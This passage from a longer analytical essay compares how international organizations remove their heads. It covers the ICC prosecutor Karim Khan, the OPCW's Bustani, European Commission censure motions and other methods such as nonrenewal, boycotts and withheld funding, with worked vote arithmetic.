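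The Trump administration nominated Claver-Carone, an American, and he took office in October 2020 for a five-year term. Every earlier president had come from Latin America. In spring 2022 the Bank's executive directors received an anonymous accusation that he was in a relationship with a woman on his staff and had favored her. They hired the law firm Davis Polk to investigate.

The firm reported in September that there was evidence of the relationship and that he had given her large pay raises. Claver-Carone denied the accusation. He complained that he had no chance to review the final report or answer its conclusions, and Khan's lawyers later made a similar complaint.

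The executive directors voted unanimously on 22 September to recommend his dismissal. The governors then voted electronically, and he ceased to be president on 26 September. The executive vice president, Reina Irene Mejía, took over that day.

He had stayed in charge throughout the investigation. The US Treasury supported his dismissal and said he had refused to cooperate fully with the investigators and had created a fear of retaliation among staff and borrowing countries. The Treasury had political reasons to be critical, since a new administration had replaced the one that nominated him. But in any investigation of a sitting president, subordinates who serve as witnesses may fear retaliation.

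### Speed and proof

Members took almost 27 months to remove Khan after the first report to the watchdog, against about six months for Claver-Carone. The clause accounts for only part of the difference. The Court lost half a year because the woman did not want to complain, and the UN investigation took about another year. A fairer comparison starts on the day the investigators delivered their findings. From then, the Bank's members took about a week, and the Court's took seven and a half months to get through the judges' panel, the Bureau's deliberations, the written submissions and the special session.

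Those months were spent on the protections in the for-cause clause, which gave Khan the opinion of three judges and two chances to answer in writing. It is doubtful that he gained enough to justify the delay, because the body most independent of the governments had no power to decide anything.

The Bank's governors did not need to prove that Claver-Carone had done what the law firm described. The directors commissioned an investigation anyway, presumably because governments wanted a reason they could defend to each other and to the public. If the law firm had been wrong, the dismissal would have been unfair but still valid under the Bank's founding agreement. The Court's treaty does require a ground for removal, so if its members were wrong about Khan, they removed him without the required ground.

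The Court's procedure also produced contradictory verdicts, which an at-will clause can hardly do. Investigators, judges, the Bureau and the Assembly each considered the same conduct, and each side could point to a stage that supported it. More stages make an error easier to catch, but that helps only if somebody has to act on the correction. In Khan's case, the judges' opinion changed neither the Bureau's recommendation nor the final result, but it gave his supporters a strong argument that the result was political.

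### Pressure from outside

It was hard to keep accusations of political motives out of Khan's case. In May 2024 his office had applied for arrest warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, his then defence minister, and leaders of Hamas. The United States, which is not a member of the Court, put sanctions on Khan and several judges. In the week before the vote, it announced a campaign to "dismantle" what it called the Court's threat to American sovereignty. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said that Khan had sought the warrants to deflect attention from his own conduct. Khan's defenders have blamed a smear campaign backed by Israeli intelligence, according to ABA Journal's *Top prosecutor for International Criminal Court ousted following sexual misconduct investigation*.

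The dates don't show which story is right. The watchdog received the first report about two weeks before Khan announced the applications, but he must have been preparing them for some time. The size of the majority counts somewhat against the idea that the warrants decided the vote. So does the reaction of Ammar Hijazi, the Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands. He had more reason than most to defend the prosecutor who sought the warrants, but he said the vote was not a proxy vote on any of the Court's investigations.

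Removing Khan also did little for anyone who wanted the warrants withdrawn, because only the judges can do that. The State Department welcomed his removal but said it would not change American plans. Pressing governments to vote against him therefore achieved less than it seemed to, although a future prosecutor may still take the vote as a warning.

The secret ballot made it harder for a powerful government to punish members for how they voted. It also means nobody can check whether some members voted to please or defy Washington. With 125 states and one vote each, an outside power would have had to sway many governments to change the result.

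The United States was the Bank's most powerful member, with 30% of the votes. Claver-Carone criticized American officials for not defending him, and their support would have made a practical difference. The borrowing countries could have dismissed him against American wishes only if nearly all of them had agreed or some of the European and Asian members had joined them. Because the United States had changed sides with a change of president, the clause was never tested against the largest shareholder. The case is evidence that an at-will clause works quickly when the main members agree, but it doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

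### Who does the work afterwards

The Bank's members elected Ilan Goldfajn, a former governor of Brazil's central bank, on 20 November 2022, and he took office a month later. The Bank went less than three months without an elected president.

The Court will go without an elected prosecutor for at least 17 months. EJIL: Talk!'s *Electing the Fourth ICC Prosecutor* (2026) calls this gap unprecedented for the leadership of one of the Court's organs. The Bureau opened the selection on 26 October 2026. Applications close at the end of January 2027, and the election should follow in December 2027, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Election of Prosecutor (2027)* (2026). By then, the deputies will have run the office for about two and a half years, counting from the start of Khan's leave.

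Some of the delay is deliberate. Critics of the 2021 election, which Khan won, complained that the Court did not check candidates' backgrounds strictly enough. This time the watchdog will vet every qualified applicant and open a confidential channel for allegations against them. EJIL: Talk! considers the new procedure an improvement but finds the same weakness as in all three earlier elections, because the informal bargaining among governments that decides the result remains unregulated. In 2020 a committee shortlisted four candidates, not including Khan, and the Bureau later added him and four others. Better vetting could make a repeat of his case less likely, but governments can still bypass it.

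The Court's work has continued. On the day of the vote, it announced that the two deputies would keep leading the prosecutor's office, as they had since May 2025. They take six-month turns in charge, according to *UCM Taraf Devletler Meclisi, yeni başsavcı seçimini Aralık 2027'de yapacak* (2026), a Turkish news report. *ICC ousts chief prosecutor Karim Khan over misconduct* (Valderama, 2026) reported that investigations are continuing, warrants remain in force, and the case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, will proceed. A prosecution office is well suited to interim leadership because most of its cases are already with judges or investigators. Deciding which new cases to open is harder for leaders who were not elected to head the office.

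Neither deputy can stand in the election, because the prosecutor and the deputies must have different nationalities and the Bureau has ruled out candidates from Senegal and Fiji, the deputies' countries. The deputies therefore have no incentive to use the interim period to campaign, but the office will certainly change hands again.

Article 46 also makes it difficult to remove a deputy during the interim period, because the Assembly can do so only on the prosecutor's recommendation and there is no prosecutor until the election. If either deputy committed serious misconduct before December 2027, the members would have to argue that an acting head can recommend the other deputy's removal, or his or her own.

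## How does the majority rule change the outcome?

The 82 votes that removed Karim Khan as prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) would not have been enough to remove a judge. Article 46 requires the votes of 84 of the 125 members to remove a judge, but only 63 to remove the prosecutor.

The two votes on José Bustani in 2002, a failed no-confidence motion in the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and his dismissal by its Conference, can be recounted in the same way. Bracketed numbers are the votes in favor that a motion would have needed, and an asterisk marks the rule that applied.

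| Rule | ICC Assembly on Khan: 82 for, 13 against, 15 abstaining; 125 members | OPCW Council on Bustani: 17 for, 5 against, 18 abstaining; 41 members | OPCW Conference on Bustani: 48 for, 7 against, 43 abstaining; 145 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast | Passes (48) | Passes (12) | Passes (28) |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Passes (64) | Passes (15) | Passes (37)* |
| More than half of those voting or abstaining | Passes (56) | Fails (21) | Fails (50) |
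| More than half of all members | Passes (63)* | Fails (21) | Fails (73) |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails (84) | Fails (28)* | Fails (97) |

*Author's calculation from the reported votes.*

Two of the figures are less certain than the rest. The figure of 145 OPCW members comes from Disarmament Diplomacy, but a small error wouldn't matter. OPCW records list 113 states at the session, and 48 votes are an absolute majority only in an organization with 95 members or fewer. In Khan's case, only the count of 82 votes is official, but his opponents would have had two-thirds of the votes cast if no more than 41 members had voted against.

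In the OPCW's Council, 41% of the members supported the American motion and it failed. The United States then took the matter to the Conference, which had an easier rule, and the dismissal passed with the support of 33% of the members. A high threshold in one body therefore does little to protect a head if the same governments can take the question to another body with an easier rule.

Recounting past votes under a different majority rule does not predict how they would have gone, because governments knew the rules when they voted. If removing Khan had taken 84 votes, his opponents would have needed only two more from the 30 members that abstained or stayed away, and they would presumably have tried harder to get them. The vote in the OPCW Conference fell 25 short of an absolute majority, a gap that is much harder to explain by a lack of effort.

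### What an abstention does

Bustani would have kept his job if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against the motion. With 25 votes against, the 48 in favor would have been just under two-thirds. Under an absolute majority rule, the 43 abstentions would have been enough to save him.

The head's supporters therefore have to find votes when the rule counts only votes cast, and the opponents have to find them when it counts all members. Only 13 members voted to keep Khan, but his opponents would have fallen short of two-thirds of all members because another 30 did not vote either way.

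Counting all members also makes removal harder when some have lost their votes over unpaid dues, which have nothing to do with the head's conduct. Of the eleven ICC members in arrears before the vote on Khan, two paid and seven received waivers, according to the United Nations transcript, so at least two probably could not vote. If all eleven had lost their votes, a rule requiring two-thirds of all members would have needed 84 votes from the remaining 114, or nearly 74%. A drafter can avoid this problem by counting only members entitled to vote.

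Counting only votes cast has the opposite weakness, because a few states can decide the matter when attendance is poor. The Assembly of States Parties requires 63 members to be present for a vote on a matter of substance. If exactly 63 came and all voted, 42 would be enough for a two-thirds majority, and fewer would be enough if some abstained.

### Open and secret ballots

In the OPCW's roll-call vote on Bustani, 44% of the states that took part abstained, compared with 14% when the ICC's members voted on Khan by secret ballot. Abstaining is the safe choice for a government that disagrees with a powerful state but doesn't want to say so, and a secret ballot gives it less reason to abstain. Many OPCW members may also have abstained out of honest doubt, because they were voting on a vague accusation that nobody independent had investigated, while the ICC's members had an investigators' report.

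If pressure caused the abstentions, an open ballot that counts only votes cast is about the worst arrangement for the head, because members who would have voted against dismissal abstain instead and are left out of the count. A secret ballot or an absolute majority requirement would have made the pressure less effective.

Secrecy also prevents the public from checking how governments voted on Khan. Two days after the OPCW vote, a British minister had to explain his government's position to Parliament (Hansard, 2002), and anyone could check his answer against the roll call. The Assembly's decision on Khan says the case was unrelated to the Court's investigations. In *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform*, Schabas (2026), a professor of international law, calls this claim impossible to verify and extremely unlikely. He thinks anger over the arrest warrant for Benjamin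 Netanyahu influenced some of the governments on the Bureau.

### Weighted votes and vetoes

Any threshold creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a motion by not voting for it. In a 125-member body, that group is 63 members under an absolute majority and 42 under two-thirds of all members. With equal votes, blocking a motion always takes a fair number of governments, but with weighted votes it may take only one.

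Suppose four members hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes. If removal requires more than half of the votes, no member can block it alone, because the other three always hold at least 60%. If removal requires three-quarters, the two largest members can each block it alone, because the votes for removal can't reach 75% without both of them. The higher threshold gives each of them a veto, even though no rule explicitly grants one.

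Weighting votes can also reverse a result. The 48 states that voted to dismiss Bustani were a third of the membership, but they included the United States, which was responsible for 22% of the budget, as well as Japan, Germany, Britain and Italy. If votes had been weighted by contributions, the motion would probably have had an absolute majority. But if the permanent members of the UN Security Council had held vetoes at the OPCW, he would have stayed, because China and Russia voted against the motion.

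A veto would have kept Bustani in office, but it is a poor way to protect an independent head. When it takes 42 governments to block a removal, the head has to keep a varied group reasonably satisfied, whereas a head whom one government can protect has a strong reason to please that government, whatever the others think. The ban on taking instructions exists to prevent that dependence.

Weighted votes and vetoes are also hard to combine with a secret ballot. In the four-member example, a result of 90% in favor shows that the smallest member did not support the motion. A veto has to come from an identifiable member, or at least from a marked ballot.

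### Two kinds of mistake

Raising the majority required to remove a head makes members less likely to dismiss one who should stay, but more likely to keep one who should go. A small change in the required majority can have a large effect.

Suppose nine governments vote on whether a director took bribes, and each, judging independently, has a 70% chance of being right. If dismissal takes five votes, they will dismiss an innocent director about 10% of the time and keep a guilty one just as often. If it takes six, they will dismiss an innocent director about 2.5% of the time but keep a guilty one 27% of the time.

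Better evidence reduces both mistakes. If each government has a 90% chance of being right and five votes are enough, each mistake happens less than once in a thousand cases. This applies the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them and becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

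The weak point is the assumption that members vote independently. Governments often vote with their region or their allies, and most of the states that dismissed Bustani had sponsored the motion. If 125 members vote in a dozen blocs, their votes contain little more information than a dozen votes would. Schabas thinks the Bureau's delegates would "vote that the earth is flat" if their capitals told them to. If he is right, requiring more votes only means that more governments must want the same result, and doesn't make the verdict on the facts more accurate.

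Khan's case also lacked better evidence. Just Security's *Before the Assembly*, an article by several lawyers with long ties to the Court, points out that the three judges who advised the Bureau had to apply the criminal standard of proof to a written record without hearing any witnesses. It concludes that such a panel could not really assess credibility. That is a good reason not to treat the panel's opinion as an acquittal. But the Assembly also relied on documents, so its members were no better placed to judge who was telling the truth.

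Opinio Juris' *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* (2026) argues that the rule allowing the Bureau to proceed against the panel's advice lacks safeguards for the prosecutor and invites abuse of political power. It also predicts that independent experts may hesitate to serve on the next panel. Just Security was more concerned about keeping an unfit prosecutor. It argues that removal under Article 46 is closer to an impeachment than to a disciplinary hearing, because governments judge whether the institution can function, within the grounds the treaty allows.

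### Proven misconduct and political complaints

Whether a director took a bribe doesn't depend on how anyone votes, but the evidence for a loss of confidence is the vote itself. The British minister said in Hansard that Bustani had lost the confidence of "a significant number" of Council members and that someone with everyone's confidence should replace him. An investigator could have checked the claim of lost confidence only by counting the members who had lost confidence in him.

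The jury theorem doesn't apply to a political complaint, because there is no right answer for the voters to find. The head's main protection is then the number of votes required for removal, so that number should be high. It should also be a share of all members, so that governments too timid to vote "no" still help the head by abstaining.

A high voting threshold is much less useful once an independent body has established misconduct. The investigation and hearing have already provided most of the protection against wrongful dismissal, so a high threshold mainly helps a guilty head who has loyal supporters. If removal required the votes of two-thirds of all members, 42 of 125 governments could keep an embezzler in office.

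A treaty that requires an independent finding of misconduct can set a lower voting threshold for dismissal, because the finding already makes dismissal harder, as a higher threshold would. Suppose a panel is wrong 10% of the time, whether the director is guilty or innocent, and the nine governments are also wrong 10% of the time when five votes are enough to dismiss. If the governments can dismiss only after the panel finds misconduct, and their errors are independent of the panel's, an innocent director loses the job only 1% of the time, but a guilty one keeps it 19% of the time. If dismissal takes six votes instead of five, a guilty director keeps the job about a third of the time.

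Requiring an absolute majority of all members would have removed Khan and kept Bustani, and many people would call both results correct. If a treaty could have only one threshold, this would be a reasonable choice. But it would have kept Bustani only because so many governments abstained. A large, united alliance could reach an absolute majority and dismiss an honest inspector, and a head with proven misconduct could survive because too few governments attended.

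Schabas proposes that a judicial body, perhaps a panel of former ICC judges, first decide whether the facts amounted to serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty. Only then could the Assembly take what he calls the essentially political decision to remove. He notes that judges already seem to make the findings of fact about other senior officials. The Assembly could make this change by amending the Court's rules, without asking each country to ratify it. But under the Assembly's own procedure, the amendment would need two-thirds of all members, or 84 votes, which is more than it took to remove Khan.

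*Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev, 2026) agrees with Khan's lawyers that the existing rules already required a separate finding of misconduct, by two-thirds of votes cast, before the vote on removal. Just Security disagrees. With 95 votes cast, the finding would have needed 64 votes and the removal 63, so Khan's opponents had enough for both. If all 125 members had voted, the finding would have needed 84. Whether a separate finding is required therefore matters mainly when attendance is high and few members abstain.

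A separate finding by the same governments also adds no new evidence. It mainly lets members distinguish between degrees of misconduct. On Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev's reading, the Assembly could also find no misconduct and close the case, whereas FIDH understood a failed removal vote to oblige the Bureau to impose a lesser penalty.

### Removal compared with appointment

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, in a choice between two options, only simple majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Any higher threshold for removal therefore favors the sitting head. A drafter who sets one should have a good reason, such as protecting the head's independence.

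Suppose an organization has 100 members. If appointment takes 51 votes and removal takes 67, then 60 members who want a different head have enough votes to elect one but not to remove the current one. If appointment takes 67 votes and removal takes 51, the same 60 members can dismiss the head, but the office may stay vacant because they need seven more votes to choose a successor.

Requiring the same number of votes to appoint and remove a head doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty. If both take 67 votes, a head can stay in office with the support of 34 members, who could never have appointed anyone on their own. That is tolerable when the term is short, because the head will soon need 67 votes again to be reappointed.

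The ICC's treaty requires an absolute majority both to elect and to remove a prosecutor, but it makes judges harder to remove than to elect. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC judicial elections 2026*, a candidate for judge needs the votes of two-thirds of members present and voting. With the same turnout as in the Khan vote, it would take 64 votes to elect a judge and 84 to remove one. The higher threshold for removal makes sense for judges because they are expected to rule against governments. The same reasoning seems to apply equally to a prosecutor, who chooses which governments' leaders to pursue.

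Removing a head over a political complaint should probably take at least as many votes as appointing one. A head who won two-thirds of the members and then lost a few over an unwelcome decision hasn't done anything wrong, and the term will end anyway. Fewer votes should be enough when an independent body has established misconduct. Appointment requires broad support so that the members trust the head, and it makes little sense for that requirement to obstruct removal once the trust has proved mistaken.

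Germany's constitution avoids a vacancy by requiring parliament to elect a successor in the same vote that dismisses a chancellor. This is attractive for political complaints, because members who merely dislike the head have to agree on somebody better. It would be a bad rule for misconduct. The OPCW's Council took almost three months after Bustani's dismissal to agree on a successor. With a similar delay under the German rule, a director who had stolen money would stay in charge for those months.

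## What do members use instead of dismissal?

Members of international organizations who could not dismiss a head, or preferred not to, have negotiated a resignation, refused a second term, stopped dealing with the head, or withheld money. Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor whenever it can agree on a successor. The closest equivalent in an international organization is the European Parliament's power to make the European Commission resign.

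### A no-confidence vote that binds

The failed no-confidence motion against José Bustani would only have invited him to resign, whereas Article 234 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) obliges the European Commission to resign if the European Parliament passes a motion of censure. Passing one requires two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all members, which is at least 361 votes in a Parliament of 720 seats.

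Turnout decides which requirement is harder to meet. If 541 members or fewer vote for or against, two-thirds of their votes is never more than 361, so a motion needs 361 votes, a majority of all members. With a higher turnout, the two-thirds requirement is harder to meet, and if all 720 members voted, a motion would need 480. A small group therefore can't bring down the Commission when attendance is poor, as it could under a rule that counted only votes cast.

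According to *The European Parliament's powers* (Del Monte, 2024), one-tenth of the members can table a censure motion, which must give reasons. The debate starts at least 24 hours after the motion is announced, and the roll-call vote takes place at least 48 hours after the debate. The delay is meant to stop members from acting "under the emotional spell of the session". If the Parliament has voted on another censure motion in the previous two months, one-fifth of the members must sign the new one.

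A successful motion forces all 27 commissioners, including the president, to resign. They stay in office to deal with "current business" until their successors arrive. The successors serve only the rest of the five-year term. The treaties don't define current business, but it probably covers routine work, urgent measures and the enforcement of EU law, and not ordinary proposals for new laws.

The Parliament cannot censure a single commissioner, so members who wanted to use censure against one dishonest commissioner would have to remove the other 26 as well. In 2023 the Parliament asked for a treaty change that would allow individual censure. For now, it can ask the Commission's president to dismiss a commissioner, and the president must either do so or explain the refusal.

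### The fall of the Santer Commission

No censure motion against the European Commission has ever passed, but the threat of one ended the Commission led by Jacques Santer. In December 1998 the European Parliament declined to approve the Commission's handling of the 1996 budget. A censure motion failed in January 1999 by 293 votes to 232. The Parliament then called for a committee of independent experts to examine how the Commission dealt with fraud, mismanagement and nepotism, and to report by 15 March.

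The experts had five weeks. According to Del Monte, they found the fraud allegations against individual commissioners unfounded but concluded that the Commission had lost control of its administration. They wrote that it was "becoming difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility". After that, another motion would almost certainly have passed.

Santer could not persuade Édith Cresson and Manuel Marín, the two commissioners at the centre of the allegations, to resign on their own, so all 20 commissioners resigned together. The Parliament did not approve a full replacement until 15 September, six months later. Marín served as acting president for part of that time, even though the procedure was meant to hold people responsible. Four of the 20 won places in the next Commission.

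Resigning before the vote also spared the commissioners a legal limit, since the treaty allowed a censured Commission to deal only with current business. When British Airways challenged a competition decision that the outgoing Commission took in July 1999, the EU's court held that the commissioners had resigned individually and voluntarily, because the Parliament had never adopted a censure motion, and so the limit did not apply to them. The present treaty puts the same limit on a Commission that resigns collectively.

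### The motions against von der Leyen

The European Parliament voted on four censure motions against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission between July 2025 and January 2026. The counts come from the Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission* for July and *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission* for October, and from EUobserver's *Fourth bid to censure von der Leyen in European Parliament fails* (2026).

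| Motion | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 (Santer) | 232 | 293 | 27 | 350 |
| July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 | 361 |
| October 2025, tabled by Patriots for Europe | 179 | 378 | 37 | 372 |
| October 2025, tabled by The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 | 361 |
| January 2026 | 165 | 390 | 10 | 370 |

*Author's calculation of the votes needed, leaving out abstentions.*

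None of the four motions against von der Leyen came as close to passing as the failed motion against Santer. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Motion of censure on the Commission* (2026), 154 members did not vote in January 2026. Even if all of them had supported the motion, it would have received less than half of the votes cast.

The July motion was mainly about the Commission's failure to release text messages that von der Leyen exchanged with the head of the drug company Pfizer while buying Covid vaccines. An EU court had ruled in May that the Commission had no plausible explanation for not having them. In *Von der Leyen Faces the Vote* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law professor Alberto Alemanno judged that this and two other charges had some evidence, but that a fourth, about interference in national elections, was mostly speculative. By January 2026 the main complaint was a trade agreement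 with the South American bloc Mercosur, which is purely a policy disagreement.

Article 234 allows both, since it requires no particular ground. A Green group official told EUobserver that members should keep censure motions for when they need them and not use them "every other month" to get headlines. Billy Kelleher, an Irish member, asked who would negotiate with President Trump if the Parliament removed von der Leyen. His question is about the vacancy that removal would leave, and it will be a good argument against almost any motion, including one that deserves to pass.

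A failed motion can still have an effect. In 1997 the Parliament rejected a motion over the Commission's handling of mad cow disease but gave the Commission six months to address its concerns, and the Commission largely complied. Alemanno thinks groups on both sides of the 2025 motion were using it to extract concessions. But the threat is weaker when a two-thirds majority is less likely. In 1999 the commissioners believed the Parliament had enough votes to dismiss them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects motion of censure against ‘von der Leyen II’ Commission* reported that four groups already knew before the July 2025 vote that none of their members would support the motion.

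Most other organizations would find this procedure hard to copy. Voters elect the European Parliament directly, so it can vote against an executive that governments chose. In an ordinary plenary body, the governments that appoint the head would also vote on the motion.

### Resigning before the vote

Paul Wolfowitz, an American, left the presidency of the World Bank in 2007 much as Santer had left the Commission. His partner, Shaha Riza, already worked at the Bank when he became its president in 2005. To avoid a conflict of interest, the Bank sent her to the US State Department but kept paying her, and Wolfowitz arranged large pay rises for her.

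The details became public in April 2007, and the Bank's staff association called on him to resign. A group of executive directors concluded that he had broken the rules on conflicts of interest. He replied that he had followed advice from the Bank's ethics committee and had acted in good faith.

The directors never voted on dismissing Wolfowitz, although the Bank's treaty let them remove him at will by a majority of the weighted votes. The United States supported him for most of the affair, but with only about a sixth of the votes it could not have saved him alone. Both sides therefore knew roughly how a vote would end. By resigning, Wolfowitz could spare the directors an open split between the American and European governments, and in return they could offer him a better exit than dismissal.

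On 17 May he announced that he would leave at the end of June. In a joint settlement, the directors accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith and said a number of people had made mistakes. The United States then nominated another American, Robert Zoellick, who took over on 1 July.

The World Bank president's departure was announced about five weeks after the outcry. The process left a muddled record, because a group of directors found that he had broken the rules and the full board then published a much kinder statement. People can cite either one on whether he committed misconduct. He also kept the title for six weeks after everyone had agreed that he should go.

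Wolfowitz probably left so quickly because the board had the power to dismiss him. If removal had required unanimity, as it does at the ITER fusion project, he could have waited to see whether his American support weakened or the press lost interest. This is only one case, but a head who is sure to survive a vote has little reason to negotiate a departure.

### Refusing a second term

Boutros Boutros-Ghali became UN Secretary-General in January 1992. In June 1996 the United States announced that it would veto a second term. It complained that he had been too slow to reform the organization, but he had also quarrelled with American officials over Bosnia and Somalia, and the Republican presidential candidate was attacking him at rallies.

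In May 1996, against American wishes, Boutros-Ghali published a UN report that doubted Israel's explanation for shelling a UN compound at Qana in Lebanon. He believed that this counted against him. Nobody outside the American government can say how much it influenced the American veto, because a state that vetoes a candidate doesn't have to give a reason or defend one before a judge.

On 19 November 1996, fourteen of the fifteen members of the Security Council voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term as UN Secretary-General, and the United States vetoed it. He suspended his candidacy in December, and the Council recommended Kofi Annan on the 13th, less than three weeks before the term ended. The United States had ended Boutros-Ghali's time in office against the wishes of every other Council member. It had needed no investigation, and he had no claim to compensation, because nobody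 had promised him a second term.

Refusing reappointment works only when a term ends. The United States turned against Boutros-Ghali publicly when he had six months left. If it had done so in his first year, it would have had to put up with him for four more. And because no Secretary-General has served more than two terms, a permanent member has no reappointment left to block once a Secretary-General has won a second term.

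A single longer term, one of the possibilities Chesterman and Franck raised, would remove the permanent members' veto over a Secretary-General's second term. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Issues emerging with respect to the 2026 appointment of the next Secretary-General*, trace the idea of a single seven-year term to two former UN officials, Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, who suggested it in 1990. A draft General Assembly resolution revived it in 2025. Unsurprisingly, at least one permanent member was thought to oppose the change.

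### Refusing to deal with the head

In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, but the General Assembly extended his first term instead. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly's president had suggested a secret ballot because the decision concerned a person, but a delegation objected and members voted by show of hands, so everyone could see who had supported him. The delegations of the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would not recognize him.

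From February 1951, when the extension began, the Soviet Union and its allies carried out the threat by treating the office as vacant. They reportedly addressed their letters to the Secretariat instead of to the Secretary-General. The UN was fighting in Korea, and its chief official could not talk to the main power on the other side.

The five delegations had argued in 1950 that the Charter requires the permanent members to agree on a Secretary-General so that the person appointed is acceptable to every member, not only to a majority. That argument failed in the Assembly, but Lie's experience gave it some practical support. A Secretary-General whom a permanent member won't speak to can run the staff and the budget, but cannot do much for peace between that member and anyone else.

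Lie announced his resignation in November 1952, 21 months into the extension, and said that a successor with the support of all five permanent members might do more for peace. American investigators were also accusing his American staff of disloyalty, and his handling of their cases had damaged his standing within the Secretariat. The boycott contributed to his departure, but it is unclear whether it would have been enough alone.

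The Soviet Union tried the same tactic against his successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, and failed. In February 1961 it withdrew its recognition of him, blaming him for the murder of Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first prime minister. Hammarskjöld had already told the Assembly that he would not resign at the demand of one great power while the smaller states wanted him to stay. He was still in office when he died that September. Members can make the job miserable and much less useful by refusing to deal with a head, but the head decides whether to leave.

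A boycott harms the organization more than the official it targets. While it lasts, the UN loses its mediator in the disputes that most need one, and the boycotting state may lose a useful channel too. The tactic doesn't work for small states. If Poland alone had refused to write to Lie, the UN would have carried on much as before.

### Holding back money

A member can withhold its contribution until the director leaves. Most organizations depend on contributions that members owe under the treaty, in shares that roughly follow their wealth. If a member that provides 22% of the budget, the share the United States paid at the OPCW, stops paying, the others must pay 28% more to keep the same budget or accept a 22% cut. If the member provides a quarter of the budget, the others must pay a third more to keep it the same.

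A threat to withhold funding puts pressure on both the other members and the director. The members may come to see the director as too expensive to keep, whatever they think of the complaint, and the director has to choose between leaving and laying off staff in order to stay. The contributor doesn't need a majority, a stated ground or a meeting. In effect, it has a power of removal that no treaty grants, and that power grows with its share of the budget.

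A member that refuses to pay its dues breaches the treaty, but the penalty comes late. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its debt reaches the amount it owed for the previous two full years. A government can therefore withhold a large sum and still vote on whether the head stays. Bustani alleged a threat to withhold dues in 2002, but the United States also had the votes to dismiss him, so his case can't show what withholding dues would have achieved on its own.

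UNESCO is a better test. The United States provided a quarter of its budget and left at the end of 1984, complaining of politicized programmes and poor management under the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow. Britain left a year later. M'Bow stayed until his second term ended in November 1987, having given up his attempt to win a third. His departure didn't bring either country back, because both governments had also objected to the programmes. Britain rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

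Members can also lawfully refuse to approve a budget. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) earns most of its income from fees for patents and trademarks, so no government could leave it short of money by not paying. In 2007, members failed to agree on the next budget after an internal audit reported that the director-general, Kamil Idris, had given a false date of birth for years. He denied wrongdoing but agreed that November to leave more than a year early. WIPO could keep spending at the old level without a new budget, so the dispute weakened his authority more than the organization's finances.

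Financial pressure is probably the most harmful of these methods to the head's independence. The contributor need not say publicly what it wants, so the head can't answer the charge and the other members can't judge it. A contributor can use the threat as effectively against a head who issues an unwelcome inspection report as against one who embezzles.

### The substitutes compared

| Method and case | Speed | What becomes public | What protects the head | Who can use it |
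|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censure (Santer) | A few days from motion to vote, six months to replace the Commission | Reasons and each member's vote | The double majority | Two-thirds of the Parliament |
| Negotiated resignation (Wolfowitz) | Five weeks to agree, six more to leave | An agreed statement | The head's bargaining position | Whoever could win a vote if the talks failed |
| Nonrenewal (Boutros-Ghali) | Up to a full term | The result, not necessarily the reasons | A guaranteed first term | At the UN, any permanent member |
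| Refusal to deal (Lie) | About two years | An open declaration | Support from other members | A state that the organization needs |
| Withheld money (M'Bow) | About three years | Varies, since a threat can be private | Other contributors willing to pay more | The largest contributors |

Only the Santer case involved an independent inquiry, which took place because the Parliament asked for one. In the other cases, the outcome depended on how much the head's opponents mattered to the organization. A head who embezzles but has the support of every great power is fairly safe from all but the first two methods, and most organizations have no equivalent of the first.

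These substitutes partly explain why powerful governments tolerate treaties without a dismissal rule. A permanent member of the Security Council can already block a Secretary-General's reappointment when the term ends, and can make the years before that unpleasant. Other states cannot add a dismissal clause on their own, because a Charter amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

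This better explains why members tolerate the lack of a dismissal clause than why the drafters left it out in 1945, when nobody had yet boycotted a Secretary-General. It also doesn't explain why small states accept the omission. They may prefer it, because a Secretary-General whom the great powers can't dismiss mid-term is of some use to them, as Hammarskjöld was in 1961.

The explanation is weakest for organizations where nobody has a veto. Edouard Saouma led the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) from 1976 to 1993, and won a third term in 1987 although the United States and several other large contributors opposed him. Unpaid American dues did not force him out either. If powerful states accepted the FAO's silence on dismissal because they thought they could remove a director-general in other ways, they were wrong in his case.

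### A head who will not leave

In all these cases the head eventually cooperated or the term ran out. Wolfowitz signed a settlement, and Lie asked the Assembly to choose a successor. Boutros-Ghali fought for a second term but left on the day his first one ended. None of the methods would have taken the office's powers from someone who refused to stop using them.

If a Secretary-General stayed in the building after the term expired, insisted that the succession was unlawful, and kept giving orders, the privileges that protect the office from governments would make it harder to remove the person. Under the UN's agreement with the United States, American police may not enter the headquarters without the Secretary-General's consent. Only the Security Council can waive a Secretary-General's immunity, and a permanent member might object. Members would correctly reply that the person no longer held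 the office, but that is the point in dispute.

The members would very likely win anyway. Their real protection is that the organization can do almost nothing without them. The staff would want their salaries, the banks would follow whoever the Assembly recognized, and governments would stop answering letters. A secretariat mostly produces documents and meetings, which are worth little if nobody accepts them.

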